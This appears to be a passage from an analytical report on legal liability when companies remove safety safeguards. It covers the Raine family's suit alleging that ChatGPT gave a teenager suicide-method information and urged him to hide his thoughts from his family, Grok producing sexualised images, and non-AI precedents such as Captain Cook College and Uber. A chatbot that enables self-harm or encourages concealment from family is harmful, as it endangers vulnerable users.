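CyberScoop lists the European Union, the United Kingdom, South Korea, Canada and Brazil among the authorities that opened formal investigations, and California's attorney general opened one too. Minnesota has banned "nudification" technology, and a court has twice refused xAI's request to block the ban. *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026), from the Minnesota Attorney General's Office, quotes the second ruling, in which the judge noted that xAI does not dispute the state's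 interest in curbing such images.

### What the Raine family alleges

Adam Raine began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024 for help with schoolwork, and within months he was telling it about his anxiety and suicidal thoughts. He died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. They allege that ChatGPT gave Adam information about suicide methods, encouraged him to hide his thoughts from his family and offered to help him write a suicide note.

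The original suit focused on how quickly OpenAI released GPT-4o, the model Adam used. In October 2025 the family amended it to also allege that OpenAI had deliberately weakened its self-harm rules twice. The *News Alert* (2025) that accompanied the amendment announced a change of legal theory "from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct". The formal claims in the *First Amended Complaint*, by the family's lawyers at Edelson PC, are still for defective design, failure to warn, negligence, unfair competition and wrongful death. None of these requires the family to prove that OpenAI intended harm, though intent could affect punitive damages.

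The Raines say that OpenAI made the first change on 8 May 2024, five days before GPT-4o launched, by replacing a rule that ChatGPT must refuse to discuss self-harm with an instruction to stay in the conversation. They say it made the second on 12 February 2025, when it took suicide and self-harm off its list of "disallowed content". They allege that OpenAI made both changes to keep users engaged.

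### The published rules compared

The rules are public, so readers can compare these allegations with the first version of OpenAI's rulebook, *Model Spec* (2024), and the version of 12 February, *Model Spec* (2025). The complaint reproduces the relevant part of the earlier 2022 guidelines.

| Version | Requests for harmful content | Conversations with someone in distress |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 guidelines | Refuse content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts acts of self-harm" | The reproduced passage has no separate guidance |
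| May 2024 Model Spec | The assistant "must not encourage or enable self-harm"; deployers and users cannot override this rule | Let users feel heard, encourage them to seek support and offer crisis resources; "should not change or quit the conversation" |
| February 2025 Model Spec | The same ban, under its own heading; deployers and users still cannot override it | Longer instructions on empathy and support; "should never change or quit the conversation"; users can override this default |

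The Raines describe the 2022 rule as a ban on "any discussion" of suicide, but the passage they reproduce covers only requests for content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm. A teenager who writes that he wants to die is not plainly asking for such content, though someone applying the word "depicts" cautiously might have refused to talk to him. The May 2024 text therefore added guidance on a situation the earlier passage barely addressed, while keeping a firm ban on helping anyone harm themselves.

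OpenAI gave examples of what it meant by not changing or quitting the conversation. In one, a user says he might kill himself. The assistant replies that it is uncomfortable and changes the subject, which OpenAI marks as a violation. The approved reply expresses sympathy and gives the numbers of crisis services. When another user asks for painless ways to die, the approved reply is a refusal. A respectable reason for this approach is that a person in crisis may take a flat "I can't answer that" as a rejection.

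Jay Edelson, one of the family's lawyers, told TIME that OpenAI gave the model a "contradictory rule" to keep the conversation going without enabling self-harm. The approved examples show that one reply can satisfy both instructions, but satisfying both over months of conversation is harder. On 26 August 2025, the day the Raines sued, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards can be less reliable in long exchanges because "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". The family can therefore argue that the instruction to stay in the conversation prolonged exchanges in which the ban on enabling self-harm was less reliable.

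The allegation about February 2025 is partly right. The self-harm ban had shared a section with the rule against giving instructions for chemical, biological and nuclear threats. OpenAI moved the ban to a section called "Take extra care in risky situations", and its new list of disallowed content did not include self-harm. But the *News Alert* is wrong that OpenAI "downgraded" the ban to an instruction to take care. OpenAI kept the ban's wording unchanged, along with the example of refusing to describe suicide methods. The new section also contains the rule against helping users build a bomb, so its mild title does not mean that OpenAI treated everything in it as discretionary. The *First Amended Complaint* acknowledges that the ban survived but alleges that OpenAI knew it was ineffective.

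The Raines seem to have misdated another alleged contradiction. They say that the rush to launch GPT-4o produced a rulebook that required ChatGPT to assume good intentions and forbade it to ask users what they intended. In the May 2024 version, OpenAI did tell the model to assume good intentions, but also to ask clarifying questions when a request was markedly unclear. The prohibition appears in the February 2025 version, which OpenAI wrote nine months after the launch. Its rule on illicit behaviour forbids the model to ask about intent in order to decide whether to refuse.

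### From the rulebook to the model

A change to a rulebook does not alter a model until the company uses the new text in training or in its instructions to the model. OpenAI stated in May 2024 that it had "not yet used the Model Spec in its current form" and planned to use it to guide researchers and the people who produce and rate training examples. The document's publication therefore does not show that OpenAI trained GPT-4o, which launched five days later, to follow the new wording. But OpenAI also said it had based parts of the document on guidance already in use, so the instruction to stay in the conversation could have reached trainers before May 2024. Internal training records would show whether it did.

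The February revision leaves a similar gap. It was the current version for the last two months of Adam's life, as OpenAI dated the next one 11 April 2025, the day he died. The Raines point out that his use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to about 300 in April, and that the share containing self-harm language rose from 1.6 to 17 percent. They attribute these increases to the revision, but a worsening illness could produce the same pattern. Running identical conversations through GPT-4o versions from before and after February would give better evidence of whether the model itself had changed.

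The Raines' allegation about monitoring may fit the definition of safeguard removal better than the changes in wording do. They say that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 percent confidence, but did not end the conversations, notify his parents or direct him to a person who could help. They add that ChatGPT reliably refused requests for copyrighted text. If this is true, OpenAI was detecting suicidal messages but had left out any step for acting on them.

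OpenAI says it automatically blocks replies that its classifiers identify as breaking the model's safety training, with stronger protection for minors. This does not fully answer the allegation, because a system that blocks bad replies may not respond to a dangerous pattern in what the user writes. The remedy also carries risks, since alerting parents could endanger some teenagers and automatically ending a conversation could leave a suicidal person alone. Referring serious cases to trained staff would avoid some of these problems, but employees would then read very private messages.

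### The shortened testing

The family had earlier claimed that OpenAI tested GPT-4o too quickly. They allege that Altman moved the launch to 13 May 2024 to get ahead of a Google event the next day, and that this "made proper safety testing impossible" (Los Angeles Times, 2025). According to the amended complaint, OpenAI squeezed months of planned evaluation into one week, and Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time to look for ways the model could cause harm.

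Some of the supporting evidence comes from OpenAI's own staff. The complaint quotes an employee who said the company planned the launch party before it knew whether the launch was safe, and reports that the preparedness team called the process "squeezed". Jan Leike, who co-led a safety team, resigned days after the launch and said safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". These statements are good evidence of haste but weaker evidence about self-harm, because the preparedness team assesses catastrophic risks and Leike's team worked on controlling much more capable future systems.

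OpenAI published more relevant test results with GPT-5 in August 2025. GPT-4o scored 100 percent on self-harm instructions when testers sent it a single harmful request, but 73.5 percent in a test using conversations of several turns. The Raines infer that OpenAI originally tested the model almost entirely with single requests, although it had designed the product for long conversations. The scores do not reveal everything OpenAI tested in 2024, but they show that a perfect score on the simpler test was weak evidence of how the model would behave in conversations like Adam's.

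### OpenAI's answers and the wider litigation

OpenAI answered the Raine suit in court on 25 November 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company called the death a tragedy but said a full reading of the chats shows it "was not caused by ChatGPT". OpenAI said the chatbot had told Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having had suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. PC Gamer reports that OpenAI also accused the family of quoting "selective portions" of the chats and gave the court the full transcripts under seal. OpenAI also cited its usage policies, which forbid using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. Edelson called the response "disturbing" and said OpenAI was trying to find fault in everyone else, including Adam.

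The number of referrals is relevant but cannot decide the case, because the ban on enabling self-harm applies to every reply. A chatbot could recommend a crisis line 100 times and still give dangerous help in another message. Adam's history bears more directly on causation. The family must show that ChatGPT's design was a substantial factor in his death, but not that he was well before he used it.

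Altman has denied that engagement drives the rules. In October 2025 he wrote that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of concern for mental health, and could now "safely relax the restrictions in most cases". He said users who wanted a more human-like personality could have one, but "not because we are usage-maxxing". OpenAI has also added safeguards since the suit, including parental controls and principles for users under 18. In 2026 it announced tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health, the kind of testing the Raines say GPT-4o lacked.

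The Raine case is now part of a larger proceeding. In February 2026, a San Francisco judge granted a petition to coordinate 12 wrongful death suits against OpenAI and stayed them until a trial judge was assigned, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026).

Courts have ruled on requests to dismiss two related cases. In one, a mother sued Character.AI, which offers chatbots that play characters, in 2024 over her son's suicide. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that the judge let most of the claims proceed and rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed in January 2026 to settle that suit and several others, so no jury decided whether the product was defective.

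The other case concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself, allegedly after ChatGPT fed his delusions. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that on 13 April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss his estate's suit on the ground that the family had also sued in state court. The ruling did not address whether OpenAI was at fault. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that in September OpenAI asked a Florida court to dismiss a suit over a mass shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn.

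State governments have brought a different kind of claim. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of deceiving the public, and parents in particular, by saying its products were safe when they were not. The states cite suicide, violence, dangerous medical advice and delusions as examples of harm. They also accuse OpenAI of testing too little before each release and of collecting children's data without proper consent. Iowa adds a claim about the testing of autonomous agents.

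A deception claim can avoid some of the Raines' difficulties, because a state that proves OpenAI's assurances were misleading may not have to connect a particular rule change to a particular death. In the Raine case, the surviving ban on self-harm helps OpenAI show that it never abandoned the safeguard, but a state could present the ban as a public promise that OpenAI did not keep. OpenAI says that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry.

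### A marketed feature and a change of wording

xAI advertised a mode for explicit images, opened the image tool to all of X and then restricted it in public steps. Its marketing is good evidence that it wanted Grok to produce sexual material, but not that it wanted images of children or of adults who had not agreed. The case therefore depends largely on what xAI knew about those images and which protections it could have added. The link between the product and the injury is comparatively short, because the image that Grok produced is itself the harm.

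The Raines rely on wording changes in a document that banned encouraging self-harm both before and after the changes. They have to show that the new wording reached the model's training, that it changed how ChatGPT replied to Adam, and that those replies contributed to his death. OpenAI directly disputes the third point. Proving the first two depends mostly on training records and older versions of the model, which OpenAI holds.

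## How courts treated removed safeguards before AI

No court has yet decided whether xAI or OpenAI wrongly removed a safeguard, but courts and prosecutors have judged similar decisions at other kinds of companies. In the closest case, an Australian college that sold online diplomas had two safeguards against enrolling people who did not understand what they were agreeing to. It dropped both to win back business. In *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024), the High Court of Australia upheld findings that this was unlawful and that a senior executive shared the liability.

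### Captain Cook College's two safeguards

Productivity Partners traded as Captain Cook College, where a whole course could cost 20,000 Australian dollars. Students could borrow their fees from the federal government, which paid the college directly. They then owed the government the fees plus 20 percent, repayable through the tax system once their income passed a threshold. The debt for each unit of study arose on its "census date", two weeks after the unit began, and students who withdrew from a unit by then owed nothing for it.

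Under this scheme a college made money by enrolling people, whether or not they studied. Captain Cook College added to the risk by using recruitment agents, who found more than 90 percent of its students and earned commission only when a recruit passed a census date. Agents might pressure people, tempt them with a free laptop or fill in their forms, and they might sign up people who lacked the literacy or computer access to take an online course. The college knew that agents were doing both, because its own registers recorded numerous cases of misconduct.

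The first safeguard was a phone call about 48 hours after someone applied, when the agent was no longer beside them. College staff checked that the applicant understood the debt and could do the course. The second was a withdrawal procedure. Staff monitored online participation in the first weeks and, before the census date, withdrew inactive students they could not reach. In May 2015 the college's data showed that about half of the agents' recruits were leaving before the first census date, largely because of this procedure.

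Enrolments had begun to fall in April. Agents complained that the process was "convoluted and difficult" and sent recruits to other colleges. In July the college made only 14 percent of its budgeted profit. On 18 August a manager urged the chief executive, Ian Cook, to keep a rigorous checking process and continue withdrawing people the college could not contact. Slides for an internal meeting the next day described the safeguards as "unnecessary barriers". On 7 September the college stopped these withdrawals and replaced its call with one the agent made to the college during enrolment, with the applicant present.

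| | 1 November 2014 to 6 September 2015 | 7 September to 18 December 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolments | 1,316 | 7,324 |
| Enrolments that passed the first census date | 806 (61%) | 6,032 (82%) |
| Of those, share with no login to the course | 27.9% | 86.5% |
| Of those, share with no part of the course completed | 81.9% | 98.9% |
| Fees the college claimed and kept | $7.4 million | $54.2 million |

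The first period lasted about ten months and the second just over three, so the college enrolled people about 17 times as fast in the second. The number who went into debt without opening their course rose from roughly 225 to 5,200, and their fees rose from $2 million to $46.1 million.

The easier process drew the agents back with more recruits, and ending the withdrawals let more of those recruits reach the census date. The table therefore compares two different groups of students, and some of the increase reflects whom the agents were recruiting. This did not help the college, because it had changed the process to bring the agents back. The trial judge found that the changes substantially caused the results, and the college did not challenge that finding.

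The college also had earlier evidence of what could happen without safeguards. In late 2014 it had discussed an audit of Sero Learning, a partner that ran the college's courses on a separate online campus without a withdrawal procedure. About 85 percent of Sero's students who passed the census date had never logged in, close to the 86.5 percent the college reached after dropping its own safeguards.

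### Liability without an intention to harm

The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), the consumer regulator, sued the college in November 2018 under section 21 of the Australian Consumer Law, which forbids conduct in trade that is "in all the circumstances, unconscionable". Courts take this to mean conduct so far outside accepted commercial standards that it offends conscience. The section also covers a "system of conduct", so the regulator could challenge the enrolment process as a whole without proving its case student by student. The Federal Court ruled against the college in 2021 and largely confirmed that ruling on appeal in 2023. The college then appealed to the High Court.

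There it argued that it had at most increased a risk, that it had not intended its agents to mislead anyone, and that unconscionability was "not a standard attracted by imperfect systems or carelessness".

Chief Justice Gageler and Justice Jagot rejected this argument on the law and on the facts. Section 21 requires courts to ignore circumstances that were not reasonably foreseeable at the time, which implies that they may consider those that were. A foreseeable rise in undetected misconduct can therefore count against a company even if nobody there wanted it. On the facts, the two judges thought "risk" too weak a word, because a risk is ordinarily a possibility, and the college knew that misconduct and unsuitable enrolments were already a regular part of its business.

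The two judges accepted that intending agents to cheat is different from intending to keep more students past the census date when some agents cheat. But the college could be liable without intending agents to cheat. It had set out to regain its market share, and it took advantage of misled and unsuitable students by keeping them enrolled and claiming their fees.

Justices Gordon and Edelman also found that the college acted intentionally. Justice Gordon drew on systems intentionality, the theory that a company's state of mind shows in the systems it adopts and runs. The changes could restore the agents' commissions only if more of these students got through, so she inferred that the college meant them to get through. Justice Edelman likewise treated the increase in such enrolments as the college's means of raising its profits. A plaintiff who has to prove intent under another law could use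 their reasoning, but would get less help from the joint judgment, which found intent unnecessary.

The college also objected to the before-and-after comparison, arguing that the court should judge the new process by ordinary commercial standards, not against the stricter process it replaced. The trial judge replied that the change, the reasons for it and its expected effects were all relevant circumstances, and the High Court of Australia saw no error in his approach. This reasoning could discourage companies from adopting safeguards, since a college that had never made the calls would have no stricter process to be compared with. But such a college might still be liable. Gordon wrote that courts may also consider a supplier's failure to protect customers from a known risk that its business model creates and from which it profits.

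Common practice was not much of a defence either. The college pointed out that government guidelines did not require a withdrawal procedure. The trial judge noted that they forbade barriers to withdrawal, and that people who do not know they are enrolled are unlikely to withdraw. But he wrote that "the situation would have been quite different" if the college had been trying to protect people from its agents and had misjudged how to do it.

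### The precautions the college kept

The college kept some protections. Its contracts still required agents to sell fairly, and it trained agents and tested them with a quiz. It kept complaints registers, let admissions staff put doubtful enrolments on hold, dismissed agents when it established misconduct and reversed some enrolments. On 20 September 2015 Cook told colleagues by email, including the parent company's chief operating officer, that the college was taking "what we believe are the necessary precautions".

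The Federal Court's appeal judges found that these measures were not enough, separately or together, and that the companies' evidence did not show that any officer believed the measures worked. The college could not have had a basis for that belief, because the evidence showed that the measures it removed, the phone call and especially the withdrawals, had materially reduced the problem.

The new call shows how a company can keep a safeguard in name after it has stopped working. The old call worked because the agent was absent. The new one consisted mainly of yes-or-no questions and scripted information, and the agent was usually present. According to Sprintlaw's *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Productivity Partners Pty Ltd*, a law firm's summary of the later penalty judgment, the recruiter directed one student's answers.

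### The chief operating officer's liability

Blake Wills was chief operating officer of the parent company, Site Group International. He usually chaired the college's monthly management meetings, and Cook reported to him. Wills knew about the changes in advance, supported them and oversaw their introduction, though he did not design them. A court can penalise anyone who was "knowingly concerned in" a breach of section 21.

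Wills argued that this required him to know that the college's conduct was against conscience. The High Court held that he had to know the essential facts, but not how a court would later characterise them. It relied on *Giorgianni v The Queen* (1985), about a man accused of procuring dangerous driving by sending an employee out in a truck with defective brakes. Prosecutors had to prove he knew the brakes were defective and could fail, but not that he knew the law would class the driving as dangerous. The rule still protects an executive who is careless or even reckless, because an accessory must have actual knowledge or be wilfully blind.

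The remaining dispute was when Wills knew enough to be liable. The appeal judges in the Federal Court accepted that on 7 September he knew about the agents' misconduct, the unsuitable recruits and the changes. He also knew that the college was making the changes to reverse its decline and that they would probably increase enrolments and revenue. But the judges doubted that he had grasped how important the safeguards were, so they dated his liability from 20 November, when he became the college's acting chief executive. The High Court restored the earlier date. Wills had taken part in discussions of the Sero audit, which showed what happened without the safeguards, and he did not need to foresee the full scale of the harm. He also chose not to testify, so the judges had no account from him to weigh against the minutes and emails.

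The Federal Court set the penalties on 27 May 2025, nearly ten years after the college dropped its safeguards. Sprintlaw reports that the court ordered the college to pay $20 million for the enrolment system and $750,000 for earlier breaches, and Site to pay $10 million. Wills received a $400,000 penalty and a three-year ban on managing companies. Cook had settled earlier, accepting a $250,000 penalty, $250,000 in costs and a three-year ban.

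The companies' penalties total less than the $54.2 million in fees, and the ACCC may never collect them. Both companies went into administration, a form of insolvency protection, weeks before the penalty hearing, and the ACCC needs the court's permission to enforce the orders against them. The sanctions on the two executives may therefore deter others more than the much larger corporate penalties.

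### Ford and Uber avoid conviction

The ACCC brought a civil case. Two American cases show how much harder it is to hold a company criminally responsible for a missing safeguard.

In *State v. Ford*, the Pinto prosecution described earlier, the victims were three teenagers in a car that a van struck from behind in August 1978. Ford called a former head of the federal road safety agency, who testified that the Pinto was about as safe as other cars of its class. In 1980 the jury acquitted the company, which had faced a maximum fine of only $30,000.

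Ford had left out a protection rather than removed one, so prosecutors could not compare the car that burned with an earlier, safer Pinto. The jury could compare it only with rival cars, and that comparison favoured Ford. Ford was acquitted, but in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.*, a civil case about another Pinto fire, a California appeal court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages in 1981.

Uber's case involved safeguards that had existed. On 18 March 2018, one of its self-driving test cars, a modified Volvo, killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian. The safety driver, whose job was to take over in an emergency, was looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show.

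The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, traced several missing layers of protection in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

- Volvo had fitted automatic emergency braking, but Uber had designed the test cars so that it switched off whenever Uber's own system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could confuse each other, and the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands.
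- Uber's own system held back emergency braking for one second after detecting a danger, to avoid violent reactions to false alarms. If full braking could no longer prevent a collision, the system did not brake hard to soften it.
- Until autumn 2017 each test car had carried two operators. Uber cut this to one after a new tablet simplified the note-taking, which allowed it to run more cars.
- Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings.

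Volvo simulated the crash with its automatic braking switched on, varying the pedestrian's movements in 20 ways. The car avoided her in 17 of the simulations and slowed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so they may overstate how well the system would have performed, but they are still good evidence that the disabled safeguard mattered.

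The NTSB named the driver's distraction as the probable cause. It found that Uber contributed to the crash by assessing risks poorly, supervising operators weakly and failing to guard against their inattention. Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's lax oversight were also contributing factors. People are bad at watching a machine that seldom fails, and the investigators concluded that Uber had not adequately recognised this danger. But the NTSB does not assign legal blame, and federal law bars the use of its reports in civil suits for damages.

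In March 2019 the county attorney handling the case decided there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. Her office did not explain why (Jones Day, 2019). She recommended further investigation of the driver, Rafaela Vasquez (Fortune, 2019). Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years' probation. Uber settled with Herzberg's family.

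Without the prosecutor's reasons, the decision is little guide to when disabling a safeguard is criminal, but the facts suggest why a case against Uber would have been difficult. Federal standards did not require emergency braking, so Uber broke none of them by switching it off. It had a technical reason for doing so and had assigned a trained person to brake instead. Its record also contained nothing like the college's many misled students. Its test cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves since September 2016, but in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the Uber. The test cars struck something in two cases, once a bent post and once a parked car.

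When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it left Volvo's emergency braking on and put a second person back in the car. It had resolved the technical problem by changing the frequency of its radars and working out with Volvo which braking command should take priority. These later changes do not prove that Uber's managers consciously disregarded the danger before the crash, which a prosecutor would have had to show.

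### What carries over to AI companies

The evidence against the story company that switched off its output filter would be much like the evidence against Captain Cook College. The company's logs record what the filter was stopping, just as the college's withdrawal data recorded what its safeguards were stopping. The company switched off the filter because a rival was growing faster, and its own sign-ups rose afterwards. If it had already tested the app without the filter, the results would serve the same purpose as the Sero audit.

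The Australian judges rejected the college's defence about its remaining precautions, looking at whether those measures worked and not just whether they existed. This may be the most useful part of the case for AI disputes. AI companies often rely on terms of use that forbid harmful requests, which resemble the college's contracts with its agents. A company that knows users break those terms cannot safely treat them as a replacement for a filter. The same reasoning bears on the Raine family's claim that OpenAI knew its remaining ban on enabling self-harm was ineffective. But the Australian judges had figures showing that the college's measures failed, and the Raines would need comparable evidence about ChatGPT.

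The harm at the college was also far more common than most harm from AI. Most students who passed a census date in the second period got nothing for their debt. The story company's filter stopped only a tiny share of replies, and few of those might lead to an injury. A court could easily call the dangerous replies inevitable, but it would have more trouble calling the overdose inevitable.

The college also received fees for each person it wronged, so it was natural to say that it took advantage of them. The story company earns its money from subscribers who enjoy the thrillers and gains almost nothing from the one who ends up in hospital. The Grok case falls somewhere in between. If the plaintiffs are right, xAI profited from demand for sexualised images, but the people who requested the images paid, not the people shown in them.

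The ACCC succeeded largely because section 21 is broad. The regulator did not need an injured plaintiff, a defective product or proof that anyone intended harm. The section is not limited to education, so it could apply to an AI company that supplies Australian customers. Plaintiffs elsewhere may have to use narrower claims. The nearest American equivalents are laws against unfair business practices, including the California law that Attorney General Bonta is using against OpenAI. Section 21 would be hard to apply to the July 2026 test, because it covers conduct connected with supplying goods or services, and the test was internal.

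Timing is another obstacle. The college could see the harm before it acted, because its agents were already misleading people and its safeguards were catching the results. A developer that leaves a safeguard out of a new model may have no such record, so it can argue more plausibly that harm was only a possibility. OpenAI would find that argument harder to make about its July test, because it had seen warning signs since May.

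Uber's crash resembles that test more closely. Each company had a technical reason for turning one safeguard off, but neither reason explains why the others were missing. A second operator would not have interfered with Uber's radar, and monitoring need not have spoiled OpenAI's measurement. A court that accepts a good reason for removing one safeguard should still ask for a separate reason for each of the others.

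## How a company is held to know something

The managers who dropped the safeguards at Captain Cook College had already discussed an audit that showed what happened without those safeguards. In a larger company, the people who know about a danger and the people who make the decision may never speak to each other. Courts then have to decide whose knowledge counts as the company's, and the rules differ between legal systems.

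Suppose the story company has grown and now has separate teams. In March its testers send the app 10,000 questions about medicines, first with the output filter on and then with it off. Dangerous replies rise from 5 to 200. The testers save a report on the company's shared drive. In April the product team, which has never seen the report, removes the filter because users complain about it. The chief commercial officer approves the new version after looking at a forecast of subscription revenue. She knows the filter is being removed but has seen no test results.

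Suppose also that it is a crime to supply a product knowing that it gives customers dangerous medical advice. This offence is imaginary, but many real ones also require knowledge. No individual at the company has committed it, because no one has all the relevant knowledge. The testers know what the app does without its filter, but not that anyone has removed it. The product team and the chief commercial officer know that the filter is gone, but not what the tests found.

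### One employee's knowledge

American federal courts start from *respondeat superior*, Latin for "let the master answer". An employer is guilty of an offence that an employee of any rank commits within the scope of their job and at least partly for the employer's benefit. The US Supreme Court accepted this rule for crimes that require intent in 1909, when it upheld the conviction of a railway whose managers had paid illegal rebates.

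A company acts only through people, and it keeps the profits from what they do. If it were not held to know what its junior staff knew, it would gain by keeping senior staff ignorant. But the rule makes companies liable even when employees disobey them. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), a purchasing agent at a hotel in Portland threatened to stop buying from a supplier that would not contribute to a fund for attracting conventions. Although his managers had told him not to, an appeals court upheld Hilton's conviction.

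Although the rule is known for being harsh, the story company probably escapes it because no single employee both knew the danger and supplied the product. That would change if one engineer had read the report and then helped to remove the filter, even if he told nobody about it.

Civil courts are more willing to hold that the company knew. They generally treat an employer as knowing anything an employee learns that is material to the employee's duties, and testers are employed to find dangers. If a poisoned user sues for negligence, the company will struggle to argue that it was unaware of the risk because the test team never passed on its report.

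### Adding up what employees know

Some American courts go further and combine what different employees know. The leading case is *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987), decided by the First Circuit, the federal appeals court for most of New England. The law required banks to report cash withdrawals of more than $10,000. On 31 occasions in 1983 and 1984, a customer withdrew more than that in cash by handing a teller several cheques at once, each for less than $10,000. The bank reported none of these withdrawals until it received a grand jury subpoena.

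The trial judge told the jury that the bank's knowledge was "the sum of the knowledge of all of the employees". If one employee knew one part of the reporting rule, a second knew another part and a third knew the rest, the bank knew the whole rule. The jury convicted the bank but acquitted the customer and two head tellers.

On appeal, the bank argued that this instruction let the jury convict it merely for having poor internal communications. The First Circuit disagreed and called the instruction "not only proper but necessary" for a company that divides its work into compartments. Without such a rule, a company could avoid being held to know something by dividing the information among so many employees that none of them understood it.

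The bank's objection is still strong, since poor communication is usually carelessness. The trial judge partly addressed it by treating wilfulness as a separate question from knowledge. To convict, the jury had to find either that an employee wilfully failed to file a report or that the bank showed "flagrant organizational indifference". She told jurors to consider how the bank taught its staff the law, whether it checked that they complied and how it responded to warnings.

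The evidence also included much more than innocent pieces of knowledge. A former teller testified that one of the head tellers knew the withdrawals were reportable but once chose not to file because the man was "a good customer". Staff suspected that he was a bookmaker, and the bank's own memo and branch manual required them to report withdrawals like his. The case therefore supports combining harmless pieces of knowledge less strongly than the wording of the instruction suggests.

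Later courts have been more cautious, especially about intent. In *United States v. LBS Bank-New York* (1990), a federal trial court held that employees' knowledge can be added up but their specific intent cannot. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), the federal appeals court in Washington overturned a verdict under the False Claims Act, which penalises knowingly false claims for government money, because the trial judge had told the jury to combine what employees knew. Under the appeals court's ruling, a plaintiff could still use a company's structure to show deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard if that structure prevented the company from learning the truth.

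An English judge took a similar view of civil fraud in *Veranova v Johnson Matthey* (2026), a dispute over the sale of a health business. The buyer argued that a false warranty was fraudulent if one executive knew the facts that made it false, even if that executive did not know what the warranty said. According to Macfarlanes' *Corporate dishonesty*, a law firm's account of the case, the judge held that at least one person must have been consciously dishonest, so the innocent states of mind of several people cannot be combined to establish fraud. He accepted that there was no clear authority on the point and gave the buyer permission to appeal.

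Macfarlanes suggest that recklessness may be easier to establish, because a court judging whether one executive was reckless could consider what another knew. The story company's testers could matter here because the chief commercial officer only had to ask for their report, which makes her failure to ask look worse.

If a court follows the Bank of New England instruction, the story company would be held to know that its app was giving dangerous advice, because the testers knew part of that fact and the product team knew the rest. The imaginary offence requires only knowledge, so the company would be guilty. If the offence also required wilfulness, prosecutors would need evidence of flagrant indifference, such as a habit of launching products without asking the testers for their results.

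### Directing minds and senior managers

Under the identification doctrine, English criminal courts traditionally held a company guilty of an offence requiring a guilty mind only if someone who was its "directing mind and will" had committed it. In *Tesco Supermarkets v Nattrass* (1971), a Tesco shop charged more for washing powder than the advertised price because its manager had failed to check the shelves. The House of Lords held that the manager was not part of Tesco's directing mind, so his failure was not Tesco's own.

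The argument for such a narrow test is that a conviction expresses blame, and few employees can fairly represent the whole company. But the test favours large companies. The owner of a small firm may both read the test report and remove the filter, while the directors of a large one seldom see either. According to Slaughter and May's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), the test in practice reached only board members and was hard to satisfy even for them.

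Parliament has widened the group of people whose crimes can make a company guilty. The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 made companies guilty of fraud, bribery and other economic crimes that a senior manager committed within their actual or apparent authority. Section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 extended this to every criminal offence from 29 June 2026. A senior manager is someone who plays a significant role in running, or deciding how to run, the whole or a substantial part of the organisation's activities. Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026) explains that a person's real influence matters more than their title, so the head of a business division could qualify.

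Slaughter and May point out that the new rule is harsher than the American one in that the manager need not have meant to benefit the company. A manager who steals from the company could in theory make it guilty of defrauding itself. Good compliance procedures are no defence, though they may persuade prosecutors not to charge the company. By May 2026 nobody had brought a prosecution under the 2023 version, so courts had not tested the limits of "senior manager" and "apparent authority".

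The story company would probably escape liability under both the old and the new English rules. Its chief commercial officer is almost certainly a senior manager and its head of product may be one, but neither knew what the tests had found. Section 250 changes whose guilt can be attributed to a company, but that person must still have any knowledge the offence requires.

The result could differ for an offence that does not require knowledge. Chambers' *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* gives gross negligence manslaughter as the clearest example of the new law. If the user had died, prosecutors could argue that the chief commercial officer had been grossly negligent and that the company shared her guilt. But the unread report might still help the defence. In *R v Rose* (2017), an optometrist failed to look properly at images of a boy's eyes that showed signs of a fatal condition. The Court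 of Appeal quashed her conviction because the risk of death must be obvious from what the defendant knew at the time, not from what a proper examination would have revealed. The chief commercial officer has a weaker defence than the optometrist if she knew that the filter existed to stop dangerous medical advice.

### Australia's corporate culture provisions

Australia's federal Criminal Code, enacted in 1995, lets prosecutors prove that a company had a guilty mind without identifying a manager who had one. A company has the necessary intention, knowledge or recklessness if it "expressly, tacitly or impliedly authorised or permitted" the offence. Prosecutors can show this through the conduct of the board or a "high managerial agent", whose duties are senior enough for their conduct to represent company policy. They can also show that the company's culture encouraged, tolerated or led to the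 breach, or that the company failed to create and maintain a culture that required compliance.

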